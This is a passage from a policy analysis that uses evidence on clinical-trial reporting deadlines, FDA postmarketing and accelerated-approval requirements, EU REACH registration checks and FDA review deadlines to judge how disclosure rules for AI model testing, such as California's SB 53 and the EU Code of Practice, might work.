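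O'Shaughnessy worries that a legal requirement could also lower the quality of the work. Companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, fears that companies will test for show, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Gujarat's experience partly supports her. The state had required audits for more than a decade, but most of the reports were worthless until the researchers changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work.

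## Did legal deadlines make drug companies report their trials?

The new audit rules in Gujarat made reports more truthful but did not get more plants to file them. The United States has been trying for almost twenty years to get companies and universities to file the results of medical trials by a fixed date. Researchers have repeatedly counted how many complied, so among precedents with compliance data, this is probably the closest to laws that make AI developers disclose their tests on time.

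Before reporting deadlines became law, sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for trials) often did not disclose bad results. SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an article from the magazine Undark reprinted by The Good Men Project. *The TrialsTracker* cites reviews which found that about half of trials went unpublished, and that trials with negative or non-significant results were twice as likely to go unpublished. A doctor who read only the published trials would have thought many drugs worked better than they did.

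### What the 2007 law requires

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 covers trials that assign people to a treatment and test a drug, biological product or device that the FDA regulates. The trials must also have some link to the United States, such as a site there. The Act excludes phase 1 trials, which are usually small first tests of safety and dose, and small feasibility studies of devices. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register run by the National Library of Medicine, held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the Act's requirements do not apply to most of them.

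A sponsor must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The trial's results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is the day researchers collect the last measurement of the main outcome. A company seeking its first approval for a product can generally delay reporting by up to two years.

The sponsor enters the number of participants, the results for each outcome and any side effects in standard tables. The law does not regulate the design or conduct of the trial, as Gottfried (2026) points out in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. A sponsor can therefore comply fully even if its trial was too small to be useful.

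For the Act's first ten years, it was often unclear which trials it covered. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect on January 18, 2017, defined coverage using information that sponsors enter in the register. The first results under it were due in January 2018. Officials had also exempted many trials from the Act's first decade, but a federal court rejected their reading of the Act in February 2020, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The campaign group TranspariMED (2020) reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, then warned companies to submit missing results from 2007 to 2017, in some cases more than a decade after the trial had finished.

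The maximum fine is $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $12,103, or over $4 million a year, by 2020 (Medical Xpress, 2020). According to FDA slides, the daily fine applies only if the sponsor fails to correct the violation within 30 days of receiving a formal Notice of Noncompliance. A sponsor could post its results three years late, on the 29th day after a notice, and owe no daily fine, so it had some reason to treat the notice as the real deadline.

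### How many sponsors reported on time

Few did in the early years. In *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that the Act very probably covered and that ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had reported results within a year for only 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%. Because the researchers had to infer which trials the Act covered, some apparent violations may have been lawful.

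DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) worked from a better list of trials, which they built using the definitions in the Final Rule. Their study in *The Lancet* identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time, or 40.9%, a finding that *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* also cites. They had reported another 964 late, which brought the total to 63.8%, and had not reported the remaining 1,523. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit, so many sponsors were weeks late rather than years.

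A later count of 13,914 trials with results due by September 2022 found no lasting improvement. The share reported on time was 38.0% in 2018, 40.9% in 2021 and 37.5% in 2022, and the median delay had grown to 480 days.

The European Union had its own register and also required sponsors to report results within a year. Goldacre and colleagues (2018) found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were clearly due. Companies and other commercial sponsors had reported 68.1% of theirs, compared with 11.0% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors.

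Companies also did better in the United States, where trials backed by the federal government were the least punctual, according to CRSToday Europe's *Study Finds Fewer Than Half of US Clinical Trials Complied* (2020). They did better even though a company has more money at stake if a trial goes badly. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, points out that large companies usually have departments to handle such duties, and argues that academic medical centres should also manage reporting centrally. A professor may have moved to another laboratory by the time the results are due, and reporting a failed treatment does little for their career. Companies also need the FDA's goodwill for their next product, although nobody has shown how much this matters.

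Some results missing from the register have been published elsewhere, so critics who treat every missing entry as a hidden trial overstate the problem. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, including many that the Act did not cover. Researchers had put results in a register for 46% of the trials and had published journal articles on 69%. Results had appeared in some form within two years for 58% of the trials and within five years for 81%. The register still has advantages over journals, because anyone can read it for free and its tables have a standard format.

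### What raised the rates

A deadline, a list of who owes a report, and a way for outsiders to see who is late are separate ingredients, and the United States added them years apart. Congress set the deadline in 2007, and the Final Rule made a usable list possible in 2017. In 2018 researchers at Oxford launched a website that shows which sponsors are late. (SB 53 has a deadline, but does not require California to publish a list of the models that need a report.)

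The deadline probably had some effect by itself, at least on drugs that reached the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials that supported approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the Act's requirements, and for all 41 that were subject to them. Of the 29 earlier trials with disappointing results, companies left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. There were only 6 such trials after the Act, and companies published all of them, 1 with a misleading interpretation.

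That is a large change, but the study is limited as evidence about sponsors in general. It covered only drugs the FDA approved, so it would not include a company that abandoned a drug and never reported the trial. It also had no comparison group, and leading medical journals had started to require registration in 2005, which would have changed some companies' behaviour anyway. Even for approved drugs, companies often post results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded one year, though some of those studies may have had lawful extensions or fallen outside the Act.

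*FDAAA legislation is working* used a better design. It compared trials that ended before the Act with two later groups, one covered by the Act and one not. If researchers everywhere were becoming more open, the uncovered group should have improved too. The study concludes that the law worked, but its sample had only 243 trials, 44 of them from before the Act. Uncovered trials also tend to be of different kinds, such as early safety tests or foreign studies, and their sponsors may have had other reasons to skip the register.

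The on-time rate was much higher after 2017 (40.9%, up from 13.4%), which suggests that a clear list helped. The increase partly reflects different ways of choosing trials, so the true gain may be smaller. Tidmarsh co-authored a before-and-after study, published in January 2025, that also found improvement after the Final Rule, especially in trials funded by the NIH. The NIH credited the rule's clearer definitions and dates for the increase, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. But on the day the rule took effect, the NIH also introduced its own reporting policy for the trials it funds, and it can withhold grants from researchers who ignore the policy. A before-and-after study can't easily separate the effect of the clearer rule from the effect of the threat to researchers' funding.

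The Oxford website, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, began soon after the first results fell due. Its front page explains, "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance." The site lists each late trial with its sponsor and the number of days overdue, and ranks the sponsors. It was cheap to build because a computer can compare the dates in the register with the deadline. The on-time rate did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019, while the tracker was running. Public ranking therefore seems to have done little to improve on-time reporting in the United States, though it may have persuaded some sponsors to post old results.

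*Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a similar effort in Germany, a public dashboard that compares university hospitals on seven practices, including whether they post trial results. The head of a hospital can ask staff about its figures, but the dashboard alone does not show whether anyone changed their conduct because of it.

Britain combined public tracking with pressure from Parliament. In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised universities for failing to report their trials, and its chair later warned that it could call those lagging behind to give evidence. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* tracked universities' policies and reporting over three years and found that both improved. Campaigners were also publishing league tables during those years, so nobody can say how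 much of the improvement came from the committee.

Still, the comparison with the rest of Europe suggests that national pressure mattered. All EU countries used the same register and deadline, and researchers tracked sponsors in all of them. But *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* reports that a few countries accounted for most of the progress. If the deadline or the tracking had caused most of the improvement, it should have been more evenly spread.

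The best evidence on any single measure to improve reporting comes from a randomised trial of email reminders. Maruani and colleagues (2014) took 379 trials that had missed the American deadline and emailed the people responsible for 190 of them, chosen at random, about the legal requirement. After three months, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. After six months, researchers had posted results for 24% of the trials in the emailed group and 14% of the others. The emails raised reporting by about ten percentage points at almost no cost, but three-quarters of the recipients had still posted nothing.

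Without a legal duty, sponsors may rarely post results on a register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 completed British trials with no results on the American register in October 2020, and American law covered only four of them. Some of these universities may have reported results on the European register or in journals instead. But international guidelines called for results within a year on whichever register a trial used, and only 1.6% of the trials in the study met that standard.

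### Notices without fines

The FDA first sends a private warning, called a Pre-Notice, and can follow it with a public Notice of Noncompliance. It was slow to use either. A records request by Reshma Ramachandran and her colleagues found only 58 Pre-Notices from 2013 to April 2021, according to RAPS, though thousands of trials were out of compliance. The FDA had sent 232 in total by April 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*. If the two counts are comparable, the FDA went from sending about seven a year to about 35.

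The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the Act. The table combines the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices with two later cases from Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

| Recipient | Notice | Response letter | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | April 27, 2021 | December 13, 2021 | None |
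| Accuitis | July 26, 2021 | May 26, 2022 | None |
| Andrey Petrikovets | August 31, 2021 | December 20, 2021 | None |
| Ocugen | April 15, 2022 | August 1, 2022 | None |
| Light Sciences Oncology | July 19, 2023 | November 22, 2023 | None |
| FADOI Foundation | December 19, 2024 | September 30, 2025 | None |
| Mezzion Pharma | January 28, 2026 | None listed | None listed |
| Gina Mantia-Smaldone | Date not listed | None listed | None listed |
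| Duchesnay | October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Addex | October 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Notices seem to work on the sponsors who get them. Acceleron had published trial results for an abandoned cancer drug in a subscription journal in 2019, but added them to the register only after the FDA threatened a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed its main test, submitted its results within the 30 days allowed. UAEM, an access-to-medicines campaign group, calls the notices "highly successful in yielding compliance". There is no comparison group, but Acceleron waited two years and then acted just after a threat, which is hard to explain if the notice made no difference.

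Other sponsors had little reason to expect a formal notice. The FDA had sent eight by mid-2026, or about one for every 375 of the 3,000-odd trials it believed were missing results. In the later count of American trials, the on-time rate was 40.7% before the first notice and 42.3% afterwards. Any deterrent effect was small, and the fall in the annual rate in 2022 suggests it didn't last.

The Oxford tracker estimates that the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. Figures like this, which campaigners often cite, overstate what officials gave up, because the daily fine starts only after a notice and a 30-day wait. The FDA would first have had to send thousands of notices, and most recipients would probably have posted their results to avoid paying.

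UAEM petitioned the FDA to put the agency's private Pre-Notices on a public dashboard, arguing that publicity might make enforcement more effective. The FDA (2024) described this argument in its reply, but its public list still covers only formal notices. Publishing every warning would have been an easy way to reveal more breaches, though it might also have embarrassed some sponsors whose trials turned out to be exempt.

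Exemptions are one reason officials moved slowly. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* describes the law as badly written and says officials have to examine each trial's files to establish that the law covers it. The FDA estimates that 29.6% of the trials due have no results, while the Oxford tracker put the figure at 21.5%. The Final Rule made the list of trials due good enough for research, but the FDA needs more certainty before it fines someone.

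On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had searched the register for trials that the law probably covered and that had ended more than a year earlier but had no posted results. Recipients had to work out for themselves whether the law required them to report results. Not all of them were at fault, since some had already submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality checks.

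TranspariMED had suggested this approach and expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results. If the messages work as well as the emails in the randomised trial, they should produce about 300 results. A message from a regulator may be more persuasive than one from researchers, but some of the sponsors who still hadn't reported by 2026 may be harder to persuade. The effect will be difficult to measure because the FDA wrote to everyone at about the same time. It could have written to a random half first and compared the two groups after six months.

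Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. Nicholas DeVito, who helped build the Oxford tracker, told Undark that telling sponsors they were late might scare enough of them into reporting, but he worried that the FDA would do it only once. The two formal notices in October suggest that the agency is still pursuing late reports. Lawyers have also begun advising sponsors to change their procedures. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) recommends contracts that name the person responsible for reporting and let the sponsor audit whether a trial site is ready to report. Such steps could make future reporting more punctual, which pursuing overdue results does not do directly.

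The European Medicines Agency also started enforcing disclosure of trial results in 2026, and campaigners were surprised by how quickly it moved, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026). Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, had found in a study awaiting peer review that about half of European trials were missing the reporting deadline on the EU's newer register.

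### What punctual reports can leave out

A sponsor can post results on time and still tell readers little. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials that compared treatments and had results on the register. Sponsors gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first main outcome in only half of these trials. A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the treatment did nothing. A reader can sometimes calculate these figures from the raw numbers, but a busy doctor is unlikely to. Where sponsors gave them, 60% of the results were statistically significant, and the share seemed much lower among the rest. Sponsors may therefore present good results more clearly than bad ones.

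Researchers can also change which outcomes they report. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had planned to measure. Of these, 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction, usually because the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The rate may differ for results posted on the register. The team could detect these changes only because the researchers had recorded their plans beforehand, so a law that required only results would have made the changes much harder to find.

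The most direct way to avoid the deadline is to misstate when a trial ended. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research by Jones and colleagues showing that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. A tracker that relies on the register would not count such a trial as late. The European register has had a related problem because national regulators supply some of its data, and an automated tracker cannot determine when results are due if nobody records that the trial has ended. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* (DeVito and Goldacre, 2022) examined the register's more than 40,000 trials after earlier work had suggested that the data were poor.

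Officials can catch some of these cases by looking for records that have not been updated. American sponsors must update the completion date within 30 days of finishing a trial and review most of the other information at least once a year. If a trial was due to finish in 2024 and its record has not been updated since, it is worth contacting the sponsor, even if the trial is still listed as ongoing.

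## Does it matter whether tests are due before or after a product is sold?

A sponsor that owes trial results has already run the trial and only has to post the results. When regulators order a test that nobody has done yet, they must decide whether the company can sell the product before the test is finished. American drug law often allows such sales, while the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, generally requires a company to file safety data before it sells a substance.

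### Studies owed after a drug goes on sale

Trials done before approval are usually small and short, so they can miss rare side effects. The FDA can therefore order a company to keep studying a drug after it goes on sale, which is called a postmarketing requirement. Before 2007, the agency mostly had to rely on written promises from companies, according to RAPS. The FDA Amendments Act, which also set the deadline for trial results, let the agency order safety studies, set a timetable for each one, and warn or fine companies that ignored it.

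Companies report their progress every year, and the FDA publishes each study's status in an online database. A study can be pending, ongoing, delayed, submitted, fulfilled or released (no longer required by the FDA). But the database is a poor audit trail because the FDA removes studies a year after marking them as fulfilled or released. For *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025), McGonigle, Naci and colleagues had to search archived copies of the database and file a freedom-of-information request for missing due dates.

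*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) covers studies the FDA ordered in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% and had not started 20%. Most of the rest were under way. *The Rheumatologist* reports that 9% of the 614 studies were delayed. The FDA replied that in 2015, 88% of all its requirements were progressing on their original schedules.

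Both counts can be right, because a study that hasn't begun is not late if its timetable gives the company more time. The FDA measured whether companies kept to their schedules, while Woloshin and colleagues also looked at whether the studies were finished. With a generous timetable, a company can meet every deadline and still leave a safety question unanswered after six years of sales. The FDA also said that new science or changes in medical care can make a study impractical or unnecessary, according to The Rheumatologist.

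Some newer results look better. RAPS reports that a study of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 found companies had completed their requirements and commitments for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. The finding covered only 59 drugs, so it may not describe postmarketing studies in general. Companies also tended to finish required studies of cancer drugs on time, according to MDedge's *Oncology postmarketing requirements mostly on schedule*, although a drug could stay on sale even if it failed the study's main test.

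### Required studies in children

Paediatric studies allow a closer comparison because, under the same law, companies plan to finish some before a medicine goes on sale and others afterwards. Since 2007, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU has had to agree a plan with regulators for studying it in children, unless they waive the duty. The company can ask to finish the studies after the medicine is on sale for adults.

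Hwang, Tomasi and Bourgeois (2018), in *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials*, tracked 326 of these trials for 122 medicines authorised between 2010 and 2014. By November 2017, companies had completed 86% of the trials they had planned to finish before authorisation and 23% of those planned for afterwards. The difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for the type of study and the area of medicine.

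These figures probably exaggerate the effect of timing. Some of the later trials may not have been due by 2017, and companies may have postponed the ones hardest to run. But companies also got regulators to move the completion dates for half of all the trials, by a median of 2.2 years. The European Commission could fine companies that broke the rules, but it had never done so.

Selling a drug can also make it harder to test. Once doctors can prescribe it, parents have less reason to enrol a child in a trial.

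American companies have been slow too. McGonigle and colleagues found that, of 222 required paediatric studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% in total. The FDA had lengthened the timetables of 57% of the studies by granting an extension or accepting a replacement study. Labels took an average of 5.7 years to show a new approval for children, and 8.3 years to show that a drug lacked evidence of safety or benefit in them, though only seven drugs were in the second group.

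The FDA can send a company a noncompliance letter only after the company misses the final deadline. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found that 65 of 137 studies were delayed and that the FDA sent letters for only nine of those. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of about four years after the letter. The FDA's notices about unreported trial results worked much better, probably because the recipients already had results to post, while a company that has not run a study can't comply within weeks.

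Until February 2026, the law also barred the FDA from seeking fines over late paediatric studies. Karst (2026) explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that the FDA can now seek penalties if a company has shown a lack of due diligence, but must first send a letter and allow 45 days for a reply. It still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over a missing paediatric study. Karst objects that these studies can cost enough to make a profitable drug worthless.

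He also describes a possible loophole. A company could get approval for a generic copy of its own drug, give up the original approval and keep selling the copy, because paediatric studies aren't required for generics. He knows of no company that has done this. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines has made companies finish their studies sooner.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA's accelerated approval pathway lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases before they have shown that patients live longer or feel better. A company can rely on an indirect measure, such as shrinking tumours, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.

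Selling a product before its tests are finished can save lives. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had given patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. If the FDA had withheld every drug until its confirmatory trial ended, patients would have lost much of that time.

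When confirmatory trials come after a drug goes on sale, patients may take it for years without anyone knowing whether it helps. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers the 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

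The inspector general's count of 35 excludes trials that companies finished late. A study described by HCPLive found that companies missed the agreed date for most confirmatory trials.

HHS OIG reported that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the accelerated approvals, with half of the withdrawals coming since January 2021. Congress had not yet strengthened the law, so the FDA may have been able to do more with its existing powers than it had done earlier. But some companies may simply have received bad results around then.

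Some trials due after a product goes on sale never establish whether it works. The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 despite serious doubts about whether it worked. In 2024, Biogen decided to give up the drug and end its confirmatory trial early, with about 1,000 patients enrolled, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

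### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on these trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets three conditions for a trial to count as "underway". The company must have started enrolling patients, it must have set a completion date that reflects diligent work, and its progress and plans must give the FDA good reason to expect the trial to finish on time. If patients would be unlikely to join or stay in the trial once the drug was on sale, the FDA may require the company to finish enrollment before approval.

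The FDA may make exceptions, for example when a trial depends on a future disease outbreak. Some patient advocates and companies had worried that a blanket rule would hinder work on rare diseases, according to Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval*. The draft guidance partly addresses this concern by also allowing exceptions for some rare diseases.

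The evidence on the reform's effect is encouraging but thin. Of 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023, 10 had confirmatory trials under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. For comparison, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* looked at 133 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 that had since been made permanent or withdrawn. In 75% of them, the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval.

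If the true rate in 2023 were still 75%, there would be about a 20% chance that at least 10 of 11 products met the standard. The law was only days old when 2023 began, so companies had probably started many of these trials before it passed. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* counts 14 new accelerated approvals by early December 2025 but does not give the number with trials under way. The reform would be much easier to judge if the FDA published that figure each year.

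Some evidence suggests that starting tests before a product is sold produces answers sooner. FDA data on cancer drugs show that full approval took an average of three years when the confirmatory trial was under way at accelerated approval, compared with 4.9 years when it started afterwards, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. But companies with more promising drugs may start their trials sooner, and these averages exclude drugs that never won full approval.

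The FDA seems willing to use its new power. Pink Sheet reports that the agency has begun turning down applications when the confirmatory studies are not far enough along. This gives companies a strong reason to start these studies, because they earn nothing from the drug until they do.

### No data, no market

Under REACH, companies may sell a substance in the EU only after they have registered it and supplied the required information, according to BfR, Germany's federal risk-assessment institute. Article 5 of REACH is titled "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and provide information about its hazards.

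Companies got extra time for chemicals that were already on the market. They had until November 30, 2010, to register those they made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, along with some especially hazardous ones at lower volumes. The deadline was May 31, 2013, for 100 tonnes or more and May 31, 2018, for one tonne or more. A company that missed its deadline could not lawfully keep selling the chemical.

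ECHA first checks, normally within three weeks, that the company has paid the fee and provided every required item. It rejects the registration if the company leaves gaps unfilled past the deadline. Under Article 20 of REACH, this completeness check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. The company can generally start selling a new substance after three weeks if ECHA has not objected.

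REACH also contains something like a postmarketing requirement. For many of the more expensive tests, including some on animals, a company files a proposal and runs the test only if ECHA agrees. It can sell the substance in the meantime.

### What ECHA and German officials found in the files

Companies submitted about 20,000 dossiers on chemicals above 100 tonnes for the 2010 deadline, judging by figures in *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. By the end of 2013, ECHA had completed 1,130 compliance checks on them and found 69% of the checked dossiers non-compliant. Common faults included poor descriptions of the substance and weak reasons for leaving out required studies. ECHA had screened the dossiers by computer before choosing which to check, so the non-compliance rate among all dossiers was probably lower.

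*Availability of health and environmental data for high tonnage chemicals under REACH* (Springer, 2015) describes a broader review, in which German officials spent less than an hour on each of 1,932 dossiers for chemicals of at least 1,000 tonnes. They compared the entries with the law's requirements on subjects such as harm to reproduction and build-up in living things. The dossiers dated from March 2014, more than three years after the deadline, and 118 contained no data on toxicity to people or the environment.

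A later round covered chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. According to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020), on average 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and 31% were too complex to decide. The share that failed ranged from 9% to 46% depending on the subject.

The 24% is a share of individual entries, although Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* treats it as a share of dossiers. The share of dossiers with at least one fault would be higher. It would be 89% if each dossier had eight entries and the faults were independent, but faults probably cluster in the work of careless companies, which would make the true figure lower than that. Even so, the German results do not contradict ECHA's much higher rate.

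Companies can reasonably reply that an unusual entry may still be lawful. REACH lets them use data from a similar substance or justify leaving out a test, and BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a German environment ministry report on the first round, says such cases need further analysis. A missing study also doesn't prove a chemical is dangerous. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, issued a statement on the German study in October 2018, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*. In 2019 Cefic launched a plan for companies to review and improve their dossiers, which suggests it accepted at least part of the criticism.

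When ECHA formally asks for missing information, a large majority of companies provide it, according to CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018). But ECHA only had to check 5% of dossiers. If a required study cost €400,000, and the worst outcome of leaving it out was having to do it later, a 5% chance of a check would make the expected cost of leaving it out €20,000. ECHA looks for suspicious dossiers, so the chance of catching a bad one should be higher than 5%.

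In 2018, ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations. Assent reports that ECHA then planned to extend its checks to about 30% of registered substances by 2027. At that rate, the expected cost in the example would rise to €120,000, still less than the cost of the study.

### What each approach secures

| Regime | Can the company sell before it finishes the test? | What the records show |
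|---|---|---|
| FDA postmarketing requirements from 2009 and 2010 | Yes | 54% complete after five to six years |
| EU paediatric trials planned for after authorisation | Yes | 23% complete by November 2017 |
| EU paediatric trials planned for before authorisation | Not under the original plan | 86% complete by November 2017 |
| Accelerated approval, 1992 to 2021 | Yes | 35 of 104 approvals with incomplete trials had one overdue |
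| Accelerated approval in 2023 | Yes, but the FDA can require the trial to have started | 10 of 11 products had a trial under way or completed |
| REACH, 100 to 1,000 tonnes | No, except for tests that ECHA must first approve | At least 24% of entries inadequate |

These records suggest that regulators have less leverage once a product is on sale. If a drug would earn $40 million a month, each month of delay in a test required for approval costs the company $40 million in sales. After approval, the same delay may cost it nothing, and finishing the test might show that the drug doesn't work. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a drug that patients rely on.

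No study in the table isolates the effect of timing, because regulators did not choose at random which tests could wait. The better figures for cancer drugs and for some recent approvals show that companies often finish tests after a drug goes on sale. A company with accelerated approval wants full approval, so it has a reason to finish the test if it expects good results. That incentive is weakest when the company expects bad results, which is when patients most need the test.

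REACH required companies to file data before selling, which gave them a strong reason to submit something, but officials did not examine most of the data before sales continued. A stricter completeness check could catch more blank or obviously inadequate entries. Someone with scientific training would still have to read the dossier to find out whether a company had used the wrong test or had a good reason for leaving one out.

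### Why "at release" does not mean "approved for release"

SB 53's transparency report is due by release, like a filing under a market-access condition. But missing the deadline is closer to being late with a postmarketing study, because the model can stay on sale. No state office has to confirm that the report is complete before customers get the model.

The EU Code of Practice is closer to REACH, because signatories agree to finish their risk assessment before placing a model on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to check its Model Report. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on sale, which gives it more power than the FDA has over a drug with a late paediatric study.

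Both sets of rules also leave some work until after release. SB 53 set no date for OpenAI's remaining repairs to the GPT-5.3-Codex cyber filter, and the Code's updates to Model Reports resemble the progress reports that drug companies file.

Suppose a developer releases a model and discloses in its report that the biology tests are still running. California could sue if the developer had promised to finish them before release, but customers would already be using the model. Under a rule like REACH's, officials could refuse the filing because the biology results were missing, though they might accept results from a test that was far too easy. If release required approval, officials could examine the test itself and block the release because the test was poor or the results were alarming.

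A deadline "at release" therefore sets when a developer must report, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Customers could easily misunderstand this. If a company truthfully said that it had filed every required report on time, a hospital choosing a model might think a regulator had judged the company's model safe.

For tests that take too long to finish before a launch, a regulator could borrow from the FDA's 2022 reform and allow release once the test is under way, with fixed dates for completing each stage. But many tests of AI models take days or weeks, whereas drug trials often take years, so AI developers have a much weaker case than drugmakers for selling a product before testing it.

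## Can a deadline make testing worse?

A deadline can get tests finished before release, but staff may rush to meet a fixed date, and a developer that controls the date may cut its testing short to suit a launch. A company that has to publish bad results has a reason not to look for them. The best evidence on rushing comes from FDA reviewers, who have worked to deadlines since the 1990s.

### Haste before a fixed date

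Companies and patients' groups complained for years that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees for extra staff, and the FDA agreed to target dates. It aimed to decide on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. After 1997, the 12-month target was cut to ten. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but the agency risked losing fee money if it fell short.

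The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate among priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992, and when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, their peak moved too.

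It is much harder to establish whether these decisions were worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They found such problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

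FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his colleagues challenged the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

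The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But if the researchers had wrongly flagged five of the 13, chance would be a plausible explanation, so a dispute over a few warnings could change the conclusion.

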